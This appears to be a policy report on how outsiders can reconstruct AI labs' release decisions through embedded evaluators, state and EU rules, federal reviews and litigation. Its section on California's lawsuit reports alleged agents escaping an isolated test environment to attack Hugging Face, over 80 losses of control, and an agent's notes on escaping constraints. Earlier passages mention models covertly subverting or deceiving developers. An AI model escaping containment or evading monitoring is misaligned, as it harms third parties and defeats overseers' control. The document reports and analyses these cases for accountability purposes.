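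Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and intends to assess for a second time how the company monitors its models. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

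| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scope | Models, risks, incidents and practices | Covert subversion by models | Largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Alignment evaluations | Training runs and models' inner workings |
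| Access to employees | Staff may share as with a colleague, with exceptions | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Not reported | Pre-approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Internal messages | Not specified; internal tools similar to risk staff's | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Attendance at meetings | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
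| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | Findings as work proceeds |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential material, but not merely unfavourable findings | Confidential material | Confidential material | Confidential material |

The entries about OpenAI's Slack rest on a statement by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said none of the assessors had access to it, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio.

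METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to allowing an audit of a release, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged information. METR could presumably ask when Anthropic's leaders chose a launch date, but it isn't required to.

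The exception for legal advice could matter a good deal. By Murati's account, the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether OpenAI's lawyers had said the model could skip the DSB. If a similar dispute arose at Anthropic, lawyers might well regard their advice as privileged. METR could then find a gap in the approval record but be unable to read the advice that explained it.

The lack of any reported right to attend safety committee meetings is less serious than it looks. If an evaluator sat in, members might hold the frank discussion beforehand, much as Swank and Visser's model predicts for committees that meet in public. Access to messages and launch plans from the preceding month would probably reveal more about the effective decision than attending the meeting.

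### The attestation rule

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bars Apollo from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may repeat a rumour or generalise from one training run to all of them. Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo had that weakness. A published report that treats a lunchtime remark as a finding could be unfair to OpenAI and damage Apollo's reputation.

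The rule should do little harm to most of Apollo's work. If an engineer mentions that a model deceived its testers, Apollo can look for the episode in the test records and publish what it finds there. But an informal decision may have no such record. If the engineer says that two executives agreed on the launch over coffee before the safety tests had finished, Apollo might have no document to check.

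If both executives confirmed the story to Apollo, their accounts would also come from employee discussions, so it is unclear whether Apollo could count them as independent proof. OpenAI would then have to attest to its own executives' conduct. If it refused, readers would learn only that Apollo had asked about something important and could not publish the answer.

Asking for an attestation may also identify the source. If only four people knew about the coffee, OpenAI could easily guess who had spoken, and the employee would have only the protection that the law or the company provides. The limits on whom Apollo can meet add to the problem, because when an employee outside the approved group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

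The agreement could handle such cases better with small changes. OpenAI could allow publication based on two separate first-hand accounts, and let Apollo describe their substance without names after giving the company ten days to correct errors. Apollo's current assignment does not cover release decisions, so the rule may never block such a finding. But if OpenAI used the same terms for an audit of a launch, the rule could keep the most useful testimony out of the report.

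### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Von Arx objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who she says "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, calls Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety, so he has a grievance, but he also knows from experience what access outside investigators need.

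Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI described METR's assignment as "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticisms rely mainly on the published terms, which readers can check.

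OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and have a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access covered the tools and models that mattered most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

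This is a fair answer for a pilot meant to study models, since Apollo does not need to read everyone's messages to test whether a model deceives its developers. But it responds poorly to the charge that OpenAI promised employee-like access, because an employee can ask a colleague why a launch date changed. Mowshowitz takes a similar middle position. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, and hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger arrangement Altman promised.

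Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs criticised Anthropic's programme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about volume is reasonable. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, at most 18 working days between them, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose work was often unreliable.

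The objection is weaker against an audit of a decision. A company releases only a few major models a year, and probably only a small group of people can approve or stop one. Two investigators with access to the launch plan, the safety reports and the relevant messages could plausibly reconstruct a single release decision in a month. They would need to establish what the deciders had learned about the training runs by each date, but would not have to understand every run themselves.

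### Who pays, who chooses and Accenture

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government, and the banks cannot replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, select their own evaluators and negotiate the terms. An evaluator that publishes something damaging may therefore worry about losing access later, even if its current agreement protects the publication.

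METR reduces its dependence on the companies it assesses by refusing payment for its assessments. It relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. However, it accepts free access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell model use, from the companies it assesses. A company that withdrew these could make both METR's assessments and its other research harder.

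Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests some independence. But Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be valuable for safety without giving the public an independent judgement.

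Accenture is a harder case for Anthropic's standard that outside evaluators of its most advanced models should be economically and operationally independent of the company they assess. Anthropic names the consulting firm as an evaluator, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. In December 2025, the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to sell AI services to large companies, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture therefore stands to earn more when its clients trust Claude.

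This does not mean Faculty's specialists would falsify a result. They may work separately from the consultants who sell Claude. Anthropic also describes its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early and more limited. To judge the specialists' independence, an outsider would need to know who pays for the evaluations, how much Accenture earns from work involving Claude, and whether the specialists' managers share in that income. Neither company appears to have published this information.

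US securities rules generally forbid an accounting firm to audit a company with which it has a direct business relationship. By that standard, Accenture should not audit how Anthropic decides on a release. Its staff could still do useful tests of the models, because METR or a government institute can repeat the tests to check the results. An auditor's finding that the committee was free to refuse the release is much harder to check when it is based on confidential messages, since nobody else may ever see them.

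## Laws and agreements that require names, records and audits

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators on terms they had negotiated themselves. Governments can make disclosure compulsory, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest AI developers. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance with its AI Act. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to inform governments and the public about severe risks, so only some provisions cover release decisions. The relevant provisions are any that require a company to name who decides, keep a record, give reasons, report departures from its own framework, or let an outsider check.

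### Dates, thresholds and penalties

California enacted the first of the three state laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

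New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first defined large developers by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Illinois's SB 315 passed the state's House by 110 votes to none in May. The bill became law in early July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it largely follows New York's and California's laws but adds a compulsory audit.

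| Instrument | Date of effect | Main threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 at the earliest | $500 million in revenue for large developers | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
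| EU code, safety and security chapter | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible since 2 August 2026 | 10^25 operations, above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six signatories | None |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. The maximum European fine is much higher, but it would be for breaking the AI Act, not the code, because the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

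### Naming the person who decides

Neither California nor New York requires a company to name the person who approves a release. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, which left approvals to "appropriate" governance bodies, would probably be enough, because these clauses don't require a job title. OpenAI's framework is more specific than California law requires, since it makes the chief executive or a designee the decision-maker.

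The amended text of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires companies to describe the same matters "in detail". It also requires a disclosure statement, in which a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it and every large developer must give the state three contacts to answer official questions. New York will not learn from this statement who approved a launch. The state could arguably correct this without a new law, because the Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services decide what information the statement must contain.

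The EU code is closer to what an investigator would want. Signatories must define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the company, who oversees the people managing them, and who provides independent assurance. The code doesn't necessarily require them to name the individuals in these roles, but officials at the European Commission's AI Office could easily ask who held a role on a given day.

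### Records and reasons

California and New York do not require companies to keep minutes of release decisions. Under their record-keeping rule, a company that redacts a document it has to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The rule does not cover meetings that left no written record.

Both states require a transparency report by launch. Most of the contents are practical, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework. The sentence in Astra's system card about the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination is one way to disclose such a step. But the company does not have to date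 the steps or explain why the results justified a release. It can also wait until launch to publish the report, which leaves outsiders no chance to object to its contents before the release.

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in May 2025, when Anthropic relaxed a security requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company could have waited until 13 June to explain the change, 22 days after the launch. It might also have argued that it owed no explanation, because it regarded the change as minor.

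A company that signs the EU code must send the AI Office a non-public report on each model with systemic risk. In it, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether people outside the company influenced the decision. It must keep supporting documents for at least ten years. METR quotes another requirement, that a company define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This lets an official compare the decision with a limit the company chose itself, ideally before it saw the test results.

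The public usually gets at most a summary of the European report, and companies can remove sensitive material from that summary. American readers will therefore learn less from this part of the code than its wording suggests, unless the AI Office acts on what it reads.

### Departures from the framework

When Microsoft offered GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, it breached the companies' own procedures. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework now breaks the law in California, and will also break the law in New York from January 2027. The most important change these laws make to release decisions is probably that state attorneys general can enforce a developer's promises about approval.

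But companies would not have to report a release that skipped a committee and hurt nobody. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a loss of control, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company whose safety committee never met would commit two violations if its system card said the committee had approved the model, but might commit only one if the card didn't mention the committee. Brief system cards are therefore legally safer, but they make decisions harder to reconstruct.

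In all three states, only the attorney general can bring a case for these violations, and must first learn that something went wrong. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and calls it "foundational but limited". That description seems fair, because a company must follow its own procedure but need not tell anyone when it doesn't. By contrast, signatories to the EU code must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and record any departures and the reasons for them.

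### Outside checks

California and New York rely on companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. A company that used none for a particular model could say so and still comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state's law requires an independent audit. California has since signed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but that process does not in itself require companies to hire an auditor.

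Illinois does require an independent third party to audit each large developer every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for compliance. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, on screening them for conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes these conflicts as financial, so Accenture's business with Anthropic might well prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic under the Illinois law.

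An audit of internal controls could include release approvals, since a company can hardly implement its framework without the approvals it prescribes. A thorough auditor might compare the dates of launch plans and safety reports, while a less thorough one might only check that every file contains a signature. Both could describe their work as an audit of controls. How thorough an audit must be will depend on auditing standards that nobody has yet had to apply to a frontier developer under this law.

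The EU code also provides for independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators mostly assess the model, so they might conclude that its safeguards work without asking when the company decided to release it.

### A decision on Monday and an approval on Friday

This hypothetical release is set in June 2028 so that all the laws and agreements in this section apply. On Monday 5 June, the chief executive and the heads of research and product agree by telephone to launch a model on Tuesday 13 June. Nobody takes notes, but the sales team confirms the date with two customers that afternoon. The final safety results arrive on Wednesday. On Friday, the safety committee named in the company's framework reads them, discusses them for forty minutes and approves the release.

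| Instrument | What would come out about Friday | What would come out about Monday | If the committee had never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Perhaps a line in the public report | Nothing | A violation, if the attorney general finds out |
| RAISE Act | Perhaps a line in the public report | Nothing, unless New York makes a further rule | A violation, if the attorney general finds out |
| SB 315 | The auditor can check the approval | Possibly the customers' confirmations | The auditor should notice |
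| EU code | A description goes to the AI Office | The telephone call, if the company answers fully | The company should record a departure |
| White House Accord | Perhaps a report to a board committee | Nothing required | No legal penalty |

In California and New York, the company could publish an accurate transparency report on 13 June without mentioning Monday. It could state that the committee approved the model after the results and before the launch, as the framework required. That would be true even if the committee's members knew that the launch was settled and saw no point in objecting.

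The Illinois auditor has a better chance, because the sales team's emails would show a firm date two days before the last results. But the auditor might not reach the file until 2029, and would then have to decide that an early promise to customers was a weakness in the company's controls. The framework doesn't prohibit such promises, so the company could reply that the phone call was ordinary planning and that the committee could still have refused.

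Of these instruments, only the EU code has wording that applies directly to what happened on Monday. A full description of how the company decided to proceed would begin with the telephone call. The company might instead describe the formal procedure, in which leaders propose and the committee approves, and an official who had never heard of the call would have little reason to doubt it. The requirement would probably work better if the AI Office also asked for the date when the company first told anyone outside it to expect the launch and the date when the committee received its evidence.

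If the company's framework had prohibited anyone from confirming a launch date until the committee had had three days with the results, Monday's confirmations would have broken the framework, and with it the law in California and New York. The state laws could then apply to the informal decision, but only because the company chose to include a precise rule. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to advise against including one, since a framework that leaves approval to "appropriate" people at an "appropriate" time is much harder to break. New York's requirement of detail may counteract this a little, depending on how strictly the new office interprets it.

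The laws are therefore much better suited to catching a bypass than ratification, which leaves the approval in place.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under its four commitments, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from everyone doing this work.

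*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The agreement creates no legal duty, but the text says that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns.

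The Accord is mainly about controlling models. Its auditor checks whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which could mean testing whether a monitor catches a model that tries to break into another system. A company could have excellent monitors and still choose its launch dates before the safety results arrive. The auditor could also examine the approval process if the company agreed to count it as one of the controls, but the Accord doesn't require the company to agree. It also doesn't require a company to name its decision-maker, keep records of decisions, explain a release or disclose a broken promise.

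The board committee is the most promising part of the Accord for release decisions. If the internal team or the auditor noticed that launches were being decided early, they could tell directors who were not managers. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024, so the Accord may change little there. It could change more at a company where safety reports went no higher than the chief executive. In the invented release, the committee would hear about Monday's call only if someone on the internal team or an auditor knew of it and thought it worth reporting.

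### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government also reviews models before release, under rules that the public cannot read. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of "covered frontier models". PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that he signed it without a public ceremony, 17 months after revoking President Biden's order on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order.

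Officials completed the detailed framework by early August and discussed it with the companies at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reconstructed its contents from other reports and people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, although one of her sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered and may use a classified benchmarking process to do so. The framework does not appear to cover models whose weights a company publishes.

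A company may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, and officials reportedly want it as close to ready for launch as possible. By that stage, the company may already be planning the launch, so a serious finding would require it to reverse its plans. Reviewing an earlier version would leave more room for change, but officials might then approve a different model from the one customers receive.

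The reported security conditions could also affect the company's own review. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company would limit its employees' access. The logs would be useful to an auditor. But if the access limits applied to safety staff, they might lose their last few weeks of testing, and the SAG or its equivalent would have to rely on results from before the government's review began. It is unclear from Nolan's account how strict the limits would be.

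In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not published the framework. Neither the government nor a company has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". A full 30-day review ending at Astra's launch on 3 September would have begun on 4 August, two days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, but the review may well have been shorter. Without the review's dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG made its recommendation before or after the government gave its view.

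### GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

The government influenced a release before the framework was complete. The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported that Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had requested it. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

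Altman may have made the final decision on the launch as OpenAI's framework requires. But government officials, who have no place in OpenAI's approval chain, effectively decided who could use GPT-5.6 during the preview. The SAG could still have recommended stricter safeguards or no launch, but advice that a wider release was safe would have made no difference during those weeks.

A request can have this effect even when a company is free to refuse it. One of The Information's sources said that Altman considered the staggered release the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible. He seems to have expected that refusing would delay wide release further or do the company more harm. The request also followed what The Information called a "tense showdown" between the administration and Anthropic, which other companies would have noticed. This is Friedrich's rule of anticipated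 reactions, with the government in Parliament's place. After one public confrontation, officials may only need to mention a preference, and companies may eventually plan around it without being asked.

The effect on safety could be good or bad. The request for GPT-5.6 made the release slower and narrower, which gave OpenAI some time to find problems while the model had few users. But a company's leaders could use a favourable government review to silence an internal objection. A committee member who still had doubts would appear to be arguing against the government as well as the chief executive, even if officials had tested only for hacking and the member was worried about biology.

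The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raises a related question, because suspending a model reverses an approval that the company has already given. To determine who made the effective decision and when, an outsider would need to know who first asked for the suspension, whether that person had legal authority to order it, and whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made a new determination before access ended. If the officer only documented an agreement between executives and officials, the new determination was ratification. The officials' involvement would be preparation if they had supplied evidence and left the officer free to keep the model available.

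The state laws would reveal little about such requests. A transparency report must list general restrictions on a model's use, so OpenAI would have to disclose a limited preview but not who had asked for it. Companies may also redact information to protect national security, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The EU code again has the most relevant wording, requiring a signatory's framework to describe whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed. OpenAI might therefore have to tell EU officials about a US government request that American readers learned of from a leak.

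### Secrecy and publication

The White House did not answer CBS News' questions about why the framework is secret, but there are plausible security reasons. A published list of tests would show hostile governments which capabilities American officials worry about and which ones they can measure. Developers could train a model to do well on known tests without making it safer, and a list of the partners with early access would help anyone trying to steal a model. California's legislators accepted a similar argument when they exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, finding that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

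Groups with different views on regulation have criticised the federal secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that people are entitled to know how their government interprets the law. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer models reviewed by the government under rules it discussed with only a handful of large companies.

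Representative Lori Trahan objects more to who conducts the reviews. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian-led system, and argues that this oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could also keep secrets, but most members of Congress could question its officials more easily than they could question the head of an intelligence agency.

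There is a strong case for keeping the contents of the tests confidential, but not the procedure. An attacker learns nothing from the date OpenAI submitted Astra, the title of the official who replied, or the fact that the reply came with conditions. Outsiders could compare those facts with the dates in a system card to see whether a company's committee still had a decision to make. Some conditions would have to stay secret for a time, for instance if they revealed an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. The government could publish the dates at launch and the conditions six months later. Companies could record every request from an official, including those made by telephone, in the file their safety committee reads before it votes.

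## Courts, shareholders and employees as sources of disclosure

A telephone call about a launch date may leave no record for a transparency report to disclose. A court can still make the people on the call describe it under oath, and an employee who overheard it can report it. Shareholders can demand some of the company's records, but these may not mention the call. People mostly use these routes after something has gone wrong, so the information tends to come out long after the launch.

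### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

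California Attorney General Bonta makes the claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on "information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but has yet to prove. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of, "without proper oversight". He also alleges that the company did not follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from Headwaters Wire, adds that he accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

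If OpenAI ignored the signs, at least one identifiable person saw them and decided on a particular date to let the testing continue, whereas if the company missed them, nobody made a decision and the fault lies in the monitoring. Bonta probably can't tell which accusation to make until he has seen the company's internal records.

The public evidence of internal warnings is thin. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of a catastrophic loss of control, but their warning is general and does not address this test. Fifteen attorneys general made more specific claims in a letter to Altman on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Citing press reports, they wrote that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, that an agent had left notes on how agents could escape OpenAI's constraints, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data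 from simultaneous evaluations. If those reports are accurate, some staff may have known of weaknesses before July. It is unclear whether they told anyone who could have stopped the test.

In his summary of the case, Bonta attributes the decision to run the test to OpenAI as a whole and names no person, committee or meeting. He sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may name later. There may have been no formal approval for the lawsuit to uncover. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing risky hacking, presumably because they would have hidden what the models could do. Its published framework did not clearly require the SAG to approve such a test, so a research manager could have authorised it in a short message without bypassing anyone.

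OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. He did not say who had approved the test, though few companies would disclose that through a spokesperson on the day they were sued.

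Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. A dated list of the incidents would show how many warnings OpenAI had before July, and an investigator could then ask who had heard about each one.

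### What evidence-gathering could add

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, alleging that the company had sent only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that description is complete, the state had seen no internal messages about the test when it sued.

A lawsuit gives the state stronger means of getting information. Under California's rules, each side can demand documents, send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses in recorded sessions called depositions. The state can also require OpenAI to make the person who knows most about a subject available for questioning, such as how the company authorised its hacking evaluations. If OpenAI objects, a judge decides what it must provide.

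The state's lawyers would probably start with dated records: the test plan, the messages arranging the test, and any alerts from the weeks before the attack. They could then ask each participant separately who agreed to leave out the classifiers, who checked that the environment was isolated, and whether anyone wanted to wait. Depositions can reveal a conversation that left no written record, as Murati's did in Musk's case, but they depend on the witnesses' memory and honesty.

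The fifteen attorneys general had already demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, including those on oversight of evaluations, complaints and recommendations about safeguards, and the staff who were involved or knew. They warned that a court could penalise the company if it failed to do so, but the demand did not entitle them to read the records. Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing its own subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

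The public may see little of what the state collects. OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice, and a judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets and security details private. A settlement before trial could leave most of the evidence unpublished. California generally gives a plaintiff five years to bring a case to trial, so this one could last until November 2031. In Musk's case, the public heard sworn testimony about ChatGPT's launch roughly three and a half years later.

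Late testimony can still be useful to others. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations cited evidence from Musk's trial when it asked Bonta to revisit his office's agreement with OpenAI over the company's restructuring (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Other lawsuits could also uncover internal discussions. Florida's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*).

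The penalties in California's case could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, but it could instead count misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction the state seeks may matter more for governance, because a judge who orders OpenAI to test its models safely could also require it to record who authorises each dangerous test.

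### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers subjects including safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

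The FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives at both companies, according to an unnamed Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes this as testimony before Congress. That is probably a mistake, because the FTC takes testimony through its own investigators, who question witnesses under oath.

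Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. The agency does not appear to have announced a finding since. Its investigators could obtain messages about a particular launch if they suspected a company of misleading customers about its safety testing. But the FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential, so outsiders may learn nothing unless it sues or publishes a settlement.

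### What directors must monitor

Shareholders' rights depend on where a company is incorporated. OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are Delaware corporations, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint against them. Anthropic is also incorporated in Delaware. It and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in Texas, so the Delaware rules below do not govern them.

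The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit without shareholders, and attorneys general oversee it instead. Investors and employees hold shares in OpenAI Group. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so anyone can become a shareholder by buying one.

Delaware's law on oversight began with a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company that had paid large sums over illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about legal compliance. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and most of these claims fail.

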